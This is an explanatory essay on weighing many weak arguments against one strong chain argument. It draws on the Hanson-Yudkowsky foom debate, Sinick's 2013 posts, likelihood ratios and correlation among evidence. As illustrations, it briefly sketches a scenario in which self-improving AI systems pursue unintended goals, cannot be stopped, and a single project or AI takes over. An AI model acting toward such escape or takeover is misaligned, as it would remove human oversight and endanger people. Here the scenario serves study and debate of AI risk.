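# Many weak arguments versus one strong argument in reasoning about AI risk

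## What is the disagreement about, and where did it come from?

The disagreement is about how to reach a conclusion on questions that neither proof nor experiment can settle, such as whether advanced AI will cause a catastrophe. Some people rely on a single long argument and check whether each step holds. Others gather many weak arguments, none decisive alone, and go with the side that most of them favour. Jonah Sinick, a mathematician by training, argued for the second approach in 2013. In 2014 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, drew a related distinction between "sequence thinking" and "cluster thinking".

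Someone might argue as follows that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe this century. People will build AI systems that do AI research as well as human researchers. Those systems will improve their successors faster than society can adjust. The successors will pursue goals that their makers did not intend, and nobody will be able to stop them. This is a chain argument, which means the conclusion follows only if every step holds. Showing that humans could stop such systems would break the argument, however good the other steps are.

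Another person might defend the same claim without any such story. They might point out that many specialists take the danger seriously, that companies in a race have a reason to skimp on testing, and that people have often caused accidents with powerful new technologies before learning to handle them. Each point has an easy reply (specialists have been wrong before, accidents cost companies money, and most accidents fall far short of catastrophe). But a good reply to the point about companies doesn't weaken the point about accidents. These are converging arguments, meaning that each gives some support to the same conclusion and none depends on the others.

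### The 2008 debate about "foom"

In late 2008, five years before Sinick's post, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about how far to trust a long causal argument about AI. In a long series of blog posts, they debated whether a generally intelligent AI could "foom", their term for improving its own capabilities very quickly. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) consists mostly of these posts and the two writers' comments on them.

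Yudkowsky expected an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid growth in AI capability caused by AI systems improving AI. He thought it would be sudden and local, and he reasoned from causes to effects. An AI that can work on its own software can make itself a better programmer, then find improvements that the earlier version would have missed, and those make it better again. This work would run at the speed of computer chips instead of human thought. If each round of improvement yields enough to drive the next, capability climbs steeply. Since the loop can run inside one project, that project may be far ahead before anyone else has copied its methods.

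Hanson began from the history of economic growth. He asked readers to imagine a venture capitalist reviewing the business plan of a company named UberTool, which has found a set of tools that help improve one another. It plans to keep improving them in secret until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. Tools improve other tools all the time, he wrote, and sometimes a group of them improves unusually fast, but these bursts usually end quickly. By his count, no more than three in human history were large and lasting enough to substantially change the growth rate of the world economy.

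He then picked Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, as the real person who had come closest to the UberTool plan. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to create a rapidly improving set of tools. He understood in detail what those tools would look like and led a skilled team that built many of them. In 1968 he showed about a thousand computer professionals a working system with a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. His team had the kind of head start on self-improving tools that might let a small group overtake everyone else, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed.

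Hanson thought most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually build up across a large community of people who make and use the tools. He therefore did not attribute the failure to a missing idea. He also listed conditions that determine how far the best competitor pulls ahead, including how easily information leaks and how many standards the competitors share. Farming and industry had spread with much less inequality between winners and losers than some earlier transitions, mainly, he thought, because information leaked more easily. So he expected gains from AI to spread widely too. He asked why a single self-improving AI should be a reasonable prospect if UberTool was not.

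Yudkowsky accepted every factor on the list and added more. He relied mainly on "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He used this and the compounding of early gains to explain why the human brain took over the world and why Engelbart failed to do the same. Engelbart's tools helped people work but did not change their brains, whereas an AI could rework the system that does its thinking. Hanson replied that he was not sure he understood recursivity and did not see why AIs should have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

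Neither side had much evidence to test its view on. Engelbart's project is a single case, and it involved a team of humans rather than an AI. Three transformative bursts in all of history support a low starting probability that the next candidate will be transformative, but hardly a precise one. Yudkowsky could answer Hanson's challenge by pointing to a causal difference between Engelbart's project and a self-improving AI, but nobody in 2008 could measure how much that difference mattered.

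### Inside view and outside view

Yudkowsky and Hanson used different kinds of forecast. Yudkowsky took an inside view, which forecasts from a causal model of the case at hand. He reasoned from what a self-improving program could do to what would happen next. Hanson took an outside view, which forecasts from the record of similar cases, expert opinion or long-run trends. He asked how earlier attempts at rapid mutual improvement had turned out. Yudkowsky called his method the "weak inside view" because he thought his causal model was good enough only for loose, qualitative predictions.

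The labels fit the debate only roughly. Hanson's remarks on leaky information and small insights are causal theory, and Yudkowsky also appealed to history. When Hanson brought up Engelbart, Yudkowsky asked how Engelbart differed from the two successful takeovers of the world. He said he did not mean farming or industry, and he seems to have meant the first living things and the human brain. Much of the disagreement was therefore about which past events an AI resembles. A comparison with farming and industry suggests that the gains will be shared, while a comparison with the arrival of human intelligence suggests a single winner. The historical record does not settle which comparison is right, so someone who prefers the outside view still has to make a judgment about causes before counting past cases.

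How fast AI improves, how widely the gains spread and whether people come to harm are also separate questions, so it would be wrong to sum up Hanson's position as slow progress and Yudkowsky's as doom. Hanson took seriously the idea that a new and faster mode of growth might follow industry, but he doubted that one small group would own it. Yudkowsky said "Local vs. Global Takeoff" would have been a better title for Hanson's post on the conditions that favour one winner. He also objected to Hanson's use of "unfriendly" for a competitor that dominates the rest, because a single mind more powerful than all others could still treat people well if it had the right values.

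The contrast between inside and outside views also doesn't match the contrast between chain arguments and converging ones. Causal models tend to produce chains, since each event has to lead to the next. But a forecaster who uses only the average of one class of past cases is also relying on one argument, and choosing the wrong class spoils the whole forecast.

### A fabric and a chain

Hanson later described his own way of reasoning in a debate unrelated to AI. On 14 April 2009, he and Bryan Caplan, a fellow economist at George Mason University, debated whether liberty or economic efficiency is the better guide to policy. In his opening statement in *The Caplan-Hanson Debate*, Caplan preferred to start from particular cases in which right and wrong are obvious and generalise carefully from them, rather than offer a "phony seventeen-step" proof that murder is normally wrong.

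Hanson quoted that remark in *Ignorance About Intuitions*, a post he wrote after the debate. He described Caplan's picture of belief as a long metal chain with only one end fixed to a solid foundation. In that picture, reasoning mainly adds errors, so people should stay close to a few confident intuitions. Hanson based his own picture on the philosopher W. V. Quine's comparison of knowledge to a fabric. He imagined a large hammock of string, tied to hundreds of leaves on invisible trees. No leaf is trustworthy, but the hammock stays up as long as its owner ties each string to many others and keeps mending the ones that break.

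Caplan and Hanson both distrust long chains of argument. Caplan's remedy is to keep the chain short, and Hanson's is to support a conclusion with many arguments. They also disagreed about which of them reasoned in which way. In the debate, Caplan had accused Hanson of clinging to one abstract principle, efficiency, against every counter-example, which is nearly the opposite of relying on many arguments. People's accounts of how they reason are weak evidence of how they do reason. Hanson admitted that he had little to offer in favour of his view, and he was not sure that anyone had good data on whether people who rely more on intuition hold more accurate beliefs.

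Sinick, a former GiveWell research analyst, had thought a good deal about whether reducing AI risk was a good use of philanthropic money. In *Many Weak Arguments vs. One Relatively Strong Argument*, Sinick (2013) recounts that he used to look for a single relatively strong argument for or against it. That argument depended on inputs like a view on what kind of AI people would build by default, and his conclusions kept swinging as new evidence came in. He thanked Karnofsky and GiveWell for helping him move towards using many weak arguments instead. In a later essay, *Rationality is about pattern recognition, not reasoning*, he recalled dealing with Karnofsky for years before he understood, in 2013, how Karnofsky's beliefs rested on many small independent pieces of evidence.

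The 2008 debate is not part of that account, and Sinick did not present his post as a sequel to it. A commenter brought up Hanson's hammock under the post. Sinick did use the debate's vocabulary in a follow-up, *Many Weak Arguments and the Typical Mind*, where he recommended using many independent outside views instead of choosing between "the" outside view and Yudkowsky's weak inside view. The question that carries over from 2008 is how much to trust a long causal argument whose steps all look sound.

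### The probability behind the two kinds of argument

A little probability theory makes that question more exact. The product rule gives the probability that two things are both true:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

The second factor is a conditional probability, the probability of B given that A is true. In a longer chain, each new step gets a probability conditional on all the earlier ones. Suppose someone gives each of the four steps in the opening chain a probability of 80%, assuming the steps before it. The probability that all four hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. So a person can find every step likely and should still think the chain as a whole probably fails. With ten such steps, the probability that all of them hold falls to about 11%.

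The probability that A and B are both true is the probability of A times the probability of B given A, which can differ from the probability of B alone. Let A be the claim that AI systems come to match human AI researchers, and B the claim that AI progress speeds up enormously. Someone might put each at 50% when considering it alone. If B would be 90% likely once A had happened, the probability of both is 0.5 × 0.9, or 45%, rather than the 25% they would get by multiplying the two 50% estimates.

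Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the probability that they all hold. The conclusion may be more likely than that, because a catastrophe could happen in a way the chain leaves out. If the four steps have a 41% chance of all holding, and a catastrophe would still have a 10% chance when they do not, the total is 0.41 + 0.59 × 0.10, or about 47%. When the steps of a chain argument guarantee its conclusion, the conclusion is therefore at least as probable as the product.

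Two events are independent if learning that one has happened does not change the probability of the other. Multiplying their separate probabilities gives the probability that both happen only if they are independent. Suppose two smoke alarms each miss one fire in ten. If the misses are independent, both alarms miss the same fire one time in a hundred. If both alarms run off one unreliable power supply, and every miss comes from a power cut, they fail together and the second alarm adds no protection.

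Independence matters just as much when an outcome has several possible causes. An outcome is conjunctive if it needs all of several conditions, and disjunctive if it needs any one of them. Suppose a catastrophe could happen in three ways, each with a probability of 20%. If the three are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, about 51%, which leaves a 49% chance of at least one. If all three depend on one underlying condition, so that they happen together or not at all, the chance is only 20%. Adding conditions to a conjunctive outcome can never raise its probability, and adding routes to a disjunctive one can never lower it. People can therefore change their estimates a lot just by describing the same future in one form or the other. In *Some Clarifications*, a reply to his critics, Sinick noted that it is often far from obvious which description is right.

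An outcome is disjunctive when it could happen by any of several routes, as a catastrophe might. Converging arguments are instead pieces of evidence about whether the catastrophe will happen, and evidence combines by a different rule, which is easiest to state in odds. Odds compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives the new odds after taking the evidence into account.

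If someone starts at odds of 1 to 4 and adds three weak considerations, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, the odds rise to 2 to 4, then 4 to 4, then 8 to 4, a probability of about 67%. One strong argument with a ratio of 8 would give the same result. A consideration that points the other way has a ratio below 1, and a ratio of one half would cancel one of the three.

This arithmetic is valid only if the considerations are independent of one another both if the claim is true and if it is false. Otherwise each new ratio has to account for the evidence already counted. If all three considerations repeat one source, together they justify only one doubling, and the probability is about 33% instead of 67%. The converging case at the start of this section has the same weakness. Many specialists may take the danger seriously because they have read the chain argument and found it persuasive. For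 someone who has already weighed that argument, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, but it is still some evidence, since they might have found a faulty step and did not.

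## What did the 2013 case for many weak arguments claim?

Sinick claimed that many independent weak arguments usually give a better answer than one relatively strong argument, at least on questions about human affairs that clear-cut evidence cannot settle. He did not define either term exactly, but the weak arguments in his examples all have obvious counterarguments. A relatively strong argument is the best single case a person can build that seems to survive scrutiny.

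His view of AI risk kept shifting, as his views on important questions generally did. He recognised this instability as a bad sign, but he saw no other way to approach such questions. He hoped that his views would settle with time, but they did not.

Meanwhile, he noticed that some people seemed better at these questions. New data confirmed their beliefs more often than his. Some of their arguments struck him as so weak that he couldn't see why anyone would mention them. He eventually concluded that these people didn't depend on any one argument, but took the position that their weak arguments supported together. He called this the principle of consilience, a term for the agreement of independent lines of evidence.

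Sinick based these claims on his impressions. He did not count how often the better judges were right, and he did not return to AI risk to apply the new method. His worked example is about choosing a university degree.

### Does a quantitative degree raise earnings?

In the example, Sinick gave six arguments that majoring in a quantitative subject raises a student's expected earnings on average, and then argued against each one.

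| Argument for the claim | Counterargument |
|---|---|
| Graduates in subjects like engineering, computer science and economics earn the most. | They may have had more ability or richer families to begin with. |
| Outside medicine, law and management, the most prominent high-paying jobs are in finance and software, which need quantitative skills. | School-level mathematics may be enough for those jobs, and strict grading may hurt a student's chances of entering medical or law school. |
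| The subjects with the most intelligent students are mostly quantitative, so the degree signals intelligence to employers. | Employers may have other ways to spot intelligence, and lower grades send a bad signal. |
| Quantitative subjects measure performance more objectively, so students get more practice at testing their beliefs. | Earnings may depend more on social connections, and a heavy workload leaves less time to make them. |
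| Conventional wisdom holds that these degrees pay. | Conventional wisdom is often wrong, and here it probably comes from the correlation in the first row. |
| Sinick knew many clever people who like to attack conventional wisdom, and he had never heard them attack this piece of it. | Such people attack only a few of the many possible targets, and they may share some unknown motive for believing the claim. |

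Sinick wrote that eight years earlier he would have given up at this point, because every argument has a reply, every reply has another reply, and the question looks hopeless. By 2013 he was about 90% confident in the claim and considered that enough to act on. He was this confident because the counterarguments have little in common. To reject all six arguments, a sceptic needs to be right about family background, grading, the habits of contrarians and several other unrelated things.

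Sinick calculated that if each counterargument has a 50% chance of overpowering its argument, and the six are independent, the chance that all six arguments fail is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. He added that the counterarguments are not fully independent, since the point about grades appears twice, so nobody should be too confident in the conclusion.

The multiplication is correct, but 1.6% is the chance that no argument survives, not the chance that the claim is false. If a single surviving argument were enough to prove the claim, the claim would have at most a 1.6% chance of being false. These arguments are much weaker, and one that survives only makes the claim more probable.

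Likelihood ratios give a better idea of how confident Sinick could be. Suppose someone starts at even odds, and each surviving argument has a ratio of 2 while each defeated one has a ratio of 1, which changes nothing. On average three of the six survive. Three survivors raise the odds to 8 to 1, a probability of about 89%, while a single survivor raises it only to 67%. If the surviving arguments are weaker, with a ratio of 1.5 each, three of them bring the probability to about 77%. The 1.6% is the same in every case because it does not depend on how strong the surviving arguments are. Sinick's 90% is reasonable if his arguments were fairly good, but it does not follow from his multiplication.

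The example is also an easy one, because most people already believe its conclusion, and the fifth argument relies on that fact. A sceptic would rather see a case in which weak arguments overturned a common belief and later evidence proved them right.

### Two complaints about the single argument

For comparison, Sinick wrote out the case for the degree as one connected argument. Many well-paid jobs need some quantitative skill. A student who lacks it may learn it from the degree, and a student who already has it may still need the degree to convince employers. But the degree takes more time and makes good grades harder to get, so whether to take it depends on the student. Sinick thought this argument would be somewhat useful to someone starting university, but less useful than the list.

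Sinick complained that the connected argument leaves out conventional wisdom and the silence of his contrarian friends, which are evidence but don't fit into a story about skills and employers. A commenter objected that merging several arguments into one only changes how they are presented. Sinick replied that he had a different habit in mind, in which a person reasons that correlation is not causation, concludes that conventional wisdom probably rests on confusing the two, and then ignores conventional wisdom, having forgotten the "probably".

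Sinick also complained that relying on one strong argument makes new evidence too disruptive. When a fact turns up that has no place in the argument, the person relying on it has to rethink the whole thing, while someone with a list of weak arguments can add the fact and leave the rest alone. He thought this problem was closely related to the instability of his earlier views.

Sinick accepted that neither complaint would matter much if the single argument were very likely to be right. But he had found that outside mathematics and the hard sciences, relatively strong arguments are often much weaker than they look. He had seen this at GiveWell, which estimated how much it costs a charity to save a life. VillageReach, a charity that works to raise vaccination rates, estimated that its pilot project saved lives for less than $200 each. At the end of 2009, GiveWell gave what it called a conservative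 estimate of $545. Two years later, GiveWell estimated $1,600 for the Against Malaria Foundation, which supplies insecticide-treated bed nets. It raised this to $2,300 at the end of 2012 after Sinick found a problem in the analysis.

Even the last figure left out many small risks. Mosquitoes might evolve to bite by day, when nobody is under a net, or the donations might replace money another funder would have given. Sinick had judged each risk like this very unlikely to matter and forgotten it, without noticing how many he had dismissed.

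GiveWell's figures of $200 and $2,300 are for two different charities, so the increase doesn't show a single estimate being corrected. The figures are good evidence that an explicit calculation can look more solid than it is, but they aren't evidence that a list of weak arguments would have been more accurate.

### Why Sinick thought he had missed the method

In *Many Weak Arguments and the Typical Mind*, Sinick offered an explanation for why a mathematician interested in reasoning had not noticed that so many capable people rely on many weak arguments. He attributed it to the "typical mind fallacy", the assumption that other people's minds work like one's own. Someone who relies on single strong arguments hears another person give a weak reason for a belief, assumes that the belief rests on it, and dismisses the belief after finding a flaw in the reason. But the speaker may have many other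 reasons and may never have put much weight on that one. Sinick therefore advised paying more attention to such people's conclusions than to their stated reasons.

Sinick thought a listener would be right to dismiss someone who had only a few weak arguments, and he ranked that way of reasoning below relying on one relatively strong argument. In his view, a weak argument is often a crude generalisation, which puts a case into a class and assumes that members of the class are alike. One remedy is to study the class and narrow it until the generalisation holds. The other is to use many unrelated classes and see whether they support the same conclusion. Any one of them may be the wrong class, so this second method depends on using enough classes that are unrelated. Sinick thought that four to eight arguments were often enough and that a person could keep track of that many.

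Sinick's evidence that most capable people reason this way was anecdotal and came mainly from people he had met and from his year at GiveWell. He had also heard it about successful venture capitalists but had not yet looked into it. A commenter, also relying on anecdotal experience, replied that physicists rarely reason this way and instead look for an argument strong enough to bet a year of their career on, then add others to be extra sure. Sinick answered that a friend who worked on general relativity had told him that the best physicists rely mainly on many weak arguments.

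Lists of weak arguments may be unconvincing for another reason. *Important fact about how people evaluate sets of arguments*, a 2023 forum post written with AI risk in mind, claims that people tend to judge a position by the average quality of the arguments for it. If so, an extra weak argument can make a position look worse even though it adds to the evidence. One commenter reported that when he explained why he expected advanced AI soon, listeners would seize on a dubious item far down his list and reject the whole set. He had also concluded, contrary to Sinick, that one strong argument beats many weak ones. His experience is about persuasion, though, and a list that fails to persuade may still be good evidence.

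### Roger Penrose and arguments that seem to fail

Sinick's other main example was the physicist Roger Penrose, who suggested that quantum effects have something to do with consciousness and doubted that ordinary computers could be intelligent. Sinick thought Penrose was very unlikely to be right and had several relatively strong arguments against him. The argument on the other side was that Penrose is one of the greatest physicists of the late twentieth century, and great physicists are often right. Sinick would once have simply concluded that Penrose was wrong, but he now kept some credence in the view because Penrose might have expressed a sound idea badly or other people might have misquoted him.

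Yudkowsky objected in the comments that Penrose is wrong, so the example showed Sinick's method creating sympathy for a false conclusion. He thought it would be worrying if Sinick could not easily give cases where the method had led him to a new and correct conclusion. He also thought that one could come up with "hordes and hordes" of weak arguments against Penrose, and that Sinick seemed not to have looked for them, as if he now preferred weak arguments to strong ones.

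Sinick replied that he was only hedging, as a driver wears a seat belt without expecting a crash. In a later exchange he put the probability at around 0.5%, give or take a factor of ten, and said his old mistake had been to treat it as zero. This answers part of Yudkowsky's objection. If a person gives a 0.5% chance to each of 200 claims like Penrose's, about 199 should be false, so one false claim doesn't count against the method. But Yudkowsky was right to ask for successes. Sinick said he had many but had left them out to keep the post short.

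He conceded that the example did not fit the rest of the post. In a note added after the criticism, he agreed that consilience counts against Penrose. He said the example illustrates a different change in his thinking. He used to give weight only to arguments that stood up to scrutiny, but now gave some weight to any argument with a non-trivial chance of being right, even if it seemed to fail.

A person can adopt either idea without the other. Someone with only one argument on each side can still allow for having misjudged them, and someone who adds up dozens of weak arguments can still reject every one that faces a good objection. People on both sides of the AI risk debate should keep some weight on arguments that seem to fail, because anyone who finds a flaw in the chain argument for catastrophe could be wrong about it, and anyone who finds none could have missed one.

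### Weak arguments are easy to find for one's own side

A commenter with the username Unnamed raised the more general problem that people can easily come up with weak arguments for the side they favour, whereas wanting a conclusion to be true does not help them argue for it rigorously. They can also ignore weak opposing arguments more easily than a strong one. Sinick's own list seemed to be an example, with six arguments for the claim and none against it apart from the counterarguments.

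In his follow-up post, Sinick called this a real weakness, but a smaller one than it seems. He had meant that people should list weak arguments on both sides and compare them, not pick a position and collect support for it. When the stakes are high, they should also ask their opponents for more arguments. As for the degree, he had started out thinking the claim more likely than not, with low confidence, and had then looked further. He argued that if the claim were false, he would have come across more and better arguments against it. He had invited such arguments, and nobody had offered any.

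That is a weak test. His readers were on LessWrong, which attracted people used to mathematical reasoning, so they were hardly neutral about the value of quantitative degrees. The number of arguments someone finds is evidence for a claim only if they would probably have found fewer had it been false. If a keen advocate would find six arguments either way, finding six has a likelihood ratio of 1. Their content may still be evidence, even though their number isn't. Another commenter similarly doubted that people's success in finding weak arguments depends more on the truth than on what they already believe.

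Sinick's best answer was to change the procedure by first asking what the world would look like if the claim were true, then writing down four to eight independent predictions and checking them. A failed prediction is evidence against the claim.

An earlier post of his, about the eighteenth-century mathematician Leonhard Euler, has a good example of such checks. Euler wanted the exact value of 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 and so on, the sum of the reciprocals of the square numbers. Isaac Newton had shown that sin x equals the infinite series x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − …. Euler assumed that it also equals an infinite product with factors that match the points where sin x is zero:

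sin x = x (1 − x²/π²)(1 − x²/4π²)(1 − x²/9π²) …

Multiplying this out gives an x³ term of −(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …)x³/π². It has to equal the −x³/6 in Newton's series, so the sum must be π²/6.

Nobody had proved the product formula in 1735, and similar formulas fail for some other functions. But Euler had already calculated the sum as 1.644934, which matches π²/6 to six decimal places. His method also gave values for the sums of reciprocals of the higher even powers, which he could check by direct calculation. And the product formula led to a formula for π known since 1655. Any of these checks could have exposed a mistake. The evidence about degrees is much vaguer, because nobody knows how often Sinick's contrarian friends would have spoken up if the claim had been false.

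Sinick thought that Euler could reasonably have been more than 99.9999% sure. When a commenter asked where the figure came from, he admitted that his argument for it was not tight and called it a best guess. Another commenter pointed out that Augustin-Louis Cauchy published a proof in 1821 that the limit of a sequence of continuous functions is always continuous. The result held in many familiar cases but is false. Sinick replied that Cauchy could have found a counterexample by testing simple sequences. For example, the functions x, x², x³ and so on are all continuous between 0 and 1, but they approach a function that is 0 everywhere except at 1, where it jumps to 1. Unlike Euler, Cauchy had not, in Sinick's view, tested his result where it might have failed.

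The procedure limits wishful thinking but doesn't remove it, because people still choose which predictions to make. Sinick also accepted Unnamed's warnings that arguments may share a hidden source and that people hear more arguments from the side favored by those around them. He called these serious weaknesses and recommended using both methods together. He had already said in his first reply to Unnamed that he did not use many weak arguments in every case. He wrote that his post at least showed that many weak arguments can justify high confidence when there are no strong arguments on the other side.

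## When do many weak arguments outweigh one strong argument?

Many weak arguments outweigh one strong argument when their combined likelihood ratio is larger. Suppose someone starts at even odds and finds six independent arguments for a claim, each with a likelihood ratio of 2. Together they raise the odds to 64 to 1, a probability of 98.5%. A single argument with a ratio of 20 would raise the odds to 20 to 1, or 95%. The six weak arguments therefore outweigh the strong one, but four would not, because they would raise the odds only to 16 to 1, or 94%.

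The same calculation works when the arguments point in opposite directions. If the six weak arguments support the claim and the strong one opposes it, the odds are 64 to 20 in favor of the claim, a probability of 76%.

Philosophers disagreed about relying on many weak arguments long before Sinick. In *Some Consequences of Four Incapacities* (1868), Charles Sanders Peirce criticised Descartes for basing philosophy on a single line of inference. Peirce wanted philosophers to copy the successful sciences and rely on the number and variety of their arguments. He wrote that reasoning should be like a cable, whose fibres can be very slender provided that they are numerous and closely connected, rather than a chain, which is no stronger than its weakest link.

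Antony Flew rejected this sort of accumulation in *God and Philosophy* (1966), where he discussed how some believers treat failed proofs of God's existence as evidence when taken together. He argued that if one leaky bucket will not hold water, there is no reason to think that ten will. Richard Swinburne replied in *The Existence of God* (1979) that ten leaky buckets can hold water if someone jams them together so that the holes in one sit against the solid parts of another.

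Flew is right about any argument that would look just as good if its conclusion were false. Such an argument has a likelihood ratio of 1, so ten of them still have a combined ratio of 1. But an argument that fails as a proof can still have a ratio of 2, and ten independent arguments like that have a combined ratio of 1,024. Swinburne's condition about the holes requires this independence. Peirce's cable is a less exact analogy, because closely connected fibres share a load well, while closely connected arguments tend to fail together.

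### How much correlation costs

Statisticians measure shared error by a correlation, r, which is 0 when the errors of two sources are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. Under some simplifying assumptions, n equally strong arguments, with correlation r between every pair, count as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. Kahn (2012), in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, derived this for a group of forecasters who are equally good and equally correlated. Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me Why*, obtained the same factor for experts who report their beliefs one after another.

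Suppose each argument is like an instrument that gives a numerical reading. If the claim is true, the readings follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on +m, with variance v, which measures how noisy they are. If the claim is false, they are centred on −m with the same variance. The log likelihood ratio for a reading of x is then 2mx/v, so halving the variance doubles the weight of a reading.

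Now take the average of n readings. It still centres on +m or −m, but it is less noisy than a single reading. The sum of the readings has a variance made up of n terms of size v, one for each reading, and n(n − 1) terms of size rv, one for each reading paired with each of the others. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

v(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

Averaging six uncorrelated readings reduces the variance from v to a sixth of v, so the average has six times the weight of one reading. With r = 0.5, the variance falls only to about 0.58v, and the average has about 1.7 times the weight of one reading. If all six readings are the same, and each alone would double the odds, then with this correlation they together multiply the odds by 2 to the power 1.7, or about 3.3. Someone who started at even odds would move to 77%, compared with 98.5% if the arguments were independent.

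| Evidence, starting from even odds | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|
| Six arguments with a ratio of 2, r = 0 | 98.5% |
| One argument with a ratio of 20 | 95% |
| Six arguments with a ratio of 2, r = 0.1 | 94% |
| Six arguments with a ratio of 2, r = 0.2 | 89% |
| Six arguments with a ratio of 2, r = 0.5 | 77% |
| A hundred arguments with a ratio of 2, r = 0.5 | 80% |

The single strong argument outweighs the six weak ones once the correlation r among the six exceeds about 0.08, which is small. If the strong argument opposes the six, raising r from 0 to 0.5 lowers the probability of the claim the six support from 76% to 14%.

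Finding more arguments of the same sort helps very little. As n grows, the formula approaches 1/r, so with r = 0.5 even infinitely many arguments count as only two. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied a broader class of cases and described the upper limits as remarkably low. A ratio of 20 equals about 4.3 doublings, so once r exceeds about 0.23, no number of weak arguments with a ratio of 2 can match it.

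The formula assumes that the arguments are equally strong, that every pair has the same correlation, and that their errors are bell-shaped with the same spread whether the claim is true or false. The correlation is the one that remains once the truth of the claim is fixed. Good arguments for a true claim will agree because the claim is true, so only agreement in their errors is a reason to discount them. Few arguments about human affairs come with a numerical reading, and nobody can look up the correlation between conventional wisdom and a table of salaries. The formula is therefore better for seeing how fast a long list of arguments can lose its force than for calculating how confident to be.

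Kahn tested the effect of ignoring correlation by simulating groups of up to ten forecasters, with correlations of 0, 0.2 and 0.5, and combining their forecasts by several rules. When forecasters were uncorrelated, the rule that treats them as independent did as well as the full model. At higher correlations, its scores dropped sharply as more forecasters joined, so anyone using it would have done better with fewer forecasts. A plain average did badly when the correlation was low but matched the full model at 0.5. Because Kahn generated the data to fit his own model, the simulation shows how large the mistake is under those conditions, not how often people make it.

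Averaging forecasts works when their errors overlap. Suppose one forecaster gives 70% and another gives 80%. If they draw on separate evidence, the combined probability should be higher than either forecast, at about 88% in Kahn's example. If their errors are nearly identical, each forecast mostly repeats the other, and the combined probability should be about 75%.

Correlation has an even larger effect on the probability that everyone is wrong at once. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) includes a simulation of 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If they err independently, all 14 are wrong together about once in twenty million questions. With a correlation of 0.2 between the hidden variables that determine their errors, this happens about once in 2,000 questions, and with a correlation of 0.5, about once in 66. Each time, the person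 consulting them sees unanimous agreement and no sign of an error.

In his degree example, Sinick put the chance that all six counterarguments succeed at about 1.5% (0.5⁶ is nearer 1.6%). That figure also assumes that the counterarguments are independent. In this kind of simulation, if each has a 50% chance of succeeding and the correlation between them is 0.5, the probability that all six succeed is one in seven, or about 14%.

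### One cause behind many reasons

Sinick thought hidden dependence was probably the biggest problem with his method. In the discussion under his post, he imagined a venture capitalist deciding whether to invest in a start-up. The sector is growing, the investor's colleagues like it, the company's plan looks good and its people are impressive. All four reasons to invest could come from a bubble in the sector. The bubble would make the sector grow and attract talented people who are following everyone else. The colleagues could have failed to notice it, and the ideas that feed it could have influenced the investor's own judgement of the plan.

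Treating the signs as independent can produce a large error. Suppose that if the company is a good investment, each of the four signs has an 80% chance of appearing, independently of the others. If it is a bad investment, each has a 40% chance. Each sign then has a likelihood ratio of 2. An investor who starts at even odds, sees all four signs and treats them as independent gets odds of 16 to 1 that the company is a good investment, or a probability of about 94%.

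Now suppose a quarter of bad investments are in bubbles, and a bubble always produces all four signs. In the other bad investments, each sign appears independently with 20% probability. Each sign still appears in 40% of bad investments overall, so its ratio on its own is still 2. But all four appear together in about 25% of bad investments, almost always because of a bubble, and in 41% of good ones. The combined ratio is 1.6, which gives a 62% probability that the investment is good.

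Four signs are thus weaker evidence than one. Good companies usually have something wrong with them, whereas a bubble makes everything look right, so a perfect set of signs should make the investor suspicious. Under the formula for correlated readings, several arguments never count for less than one, because the formula assumes that correlation has the same effect whether the claim is true or false. In this example, the common cause operates only when the investment is bad.

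Investigating the bubble would help far more than finding a fifth sign. If the investor could rule out a bubble, the same four signs would raise the probability above 99%. Sinick recommended examining how each weak argument might fail. He thought arguments that fail in different ways are probably independent, while arguments that all fail in the same way are not much evidence even together. He accepted that such careful scrutiny is more typical of relying on one strong argument, and that it can do better than many weak arguments in cases like bubbles. A commenter pointed out that the investor still wouldn't know what to do after discovering that the signs aren't independent. The commenter is right, because weak evidence for an investment is not evidence against it.

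Another commenter found an overlap in Sinick's list of arguments about degrees. One argument was that graduates in quantitative subjects earn more, and another was that many prominent well-paid jobs need quantitative skills. Those jobs are part of the reason the graduates earn more, so the second argument partly repeats the first. Overlap can be harder to spot when arguments share a source rather than a subject. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (2021) gives the example of financial consultants who base their recommendations on the same dataset. A client who hears only the recommendations can't tell how much of the agreement comes from the data and how much from the consultants' separate judgement.

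Asking people for their reasons as well as their beliefs can make their combined testimony more informative. In a model by Srinivasan and colleagues, each expert's evidence consists of pieces, some of which other experts also hold. If six experts with a correlation of 0.5 report only their beliefs, together they count on average as 1.7 experts. If they also explain their reasons, a listener can identify the shared pieces and count each one once, and the six then count as between 2.0 and 3.5 experts, depending on how their evidence overlaps. The gain is largest when all the experts share the same piece and each also has evidence of their own.

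Sinick advised paying more attention to capable people's conclusions than to their stated reasons. Judging by the model, this advice has a drawback, because someone who hears only conclusions can't remove duplicate reasons. But the experts in the model can explain everything they know, whereas Sinick was talking about people who give one weak reason for a belief that rests on many. A listener could act on both points by keeping the conclusion in mind and asking for the rest of the reasons.

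### Collecting only the arguments on one side

Selective collection reduces the weight of a list of arguments, much as correlation does. Suppose twelve independent considerations bear on a claim. Each has a two-thirds chance of favouring the claim if the claim is true and a one-third chance if it is false, so a favourable consideration has a likelihood ratio of 2 and an unfavourable one has a ratio of one half. An advocate looks through all twelve and presents six that favour the claim.

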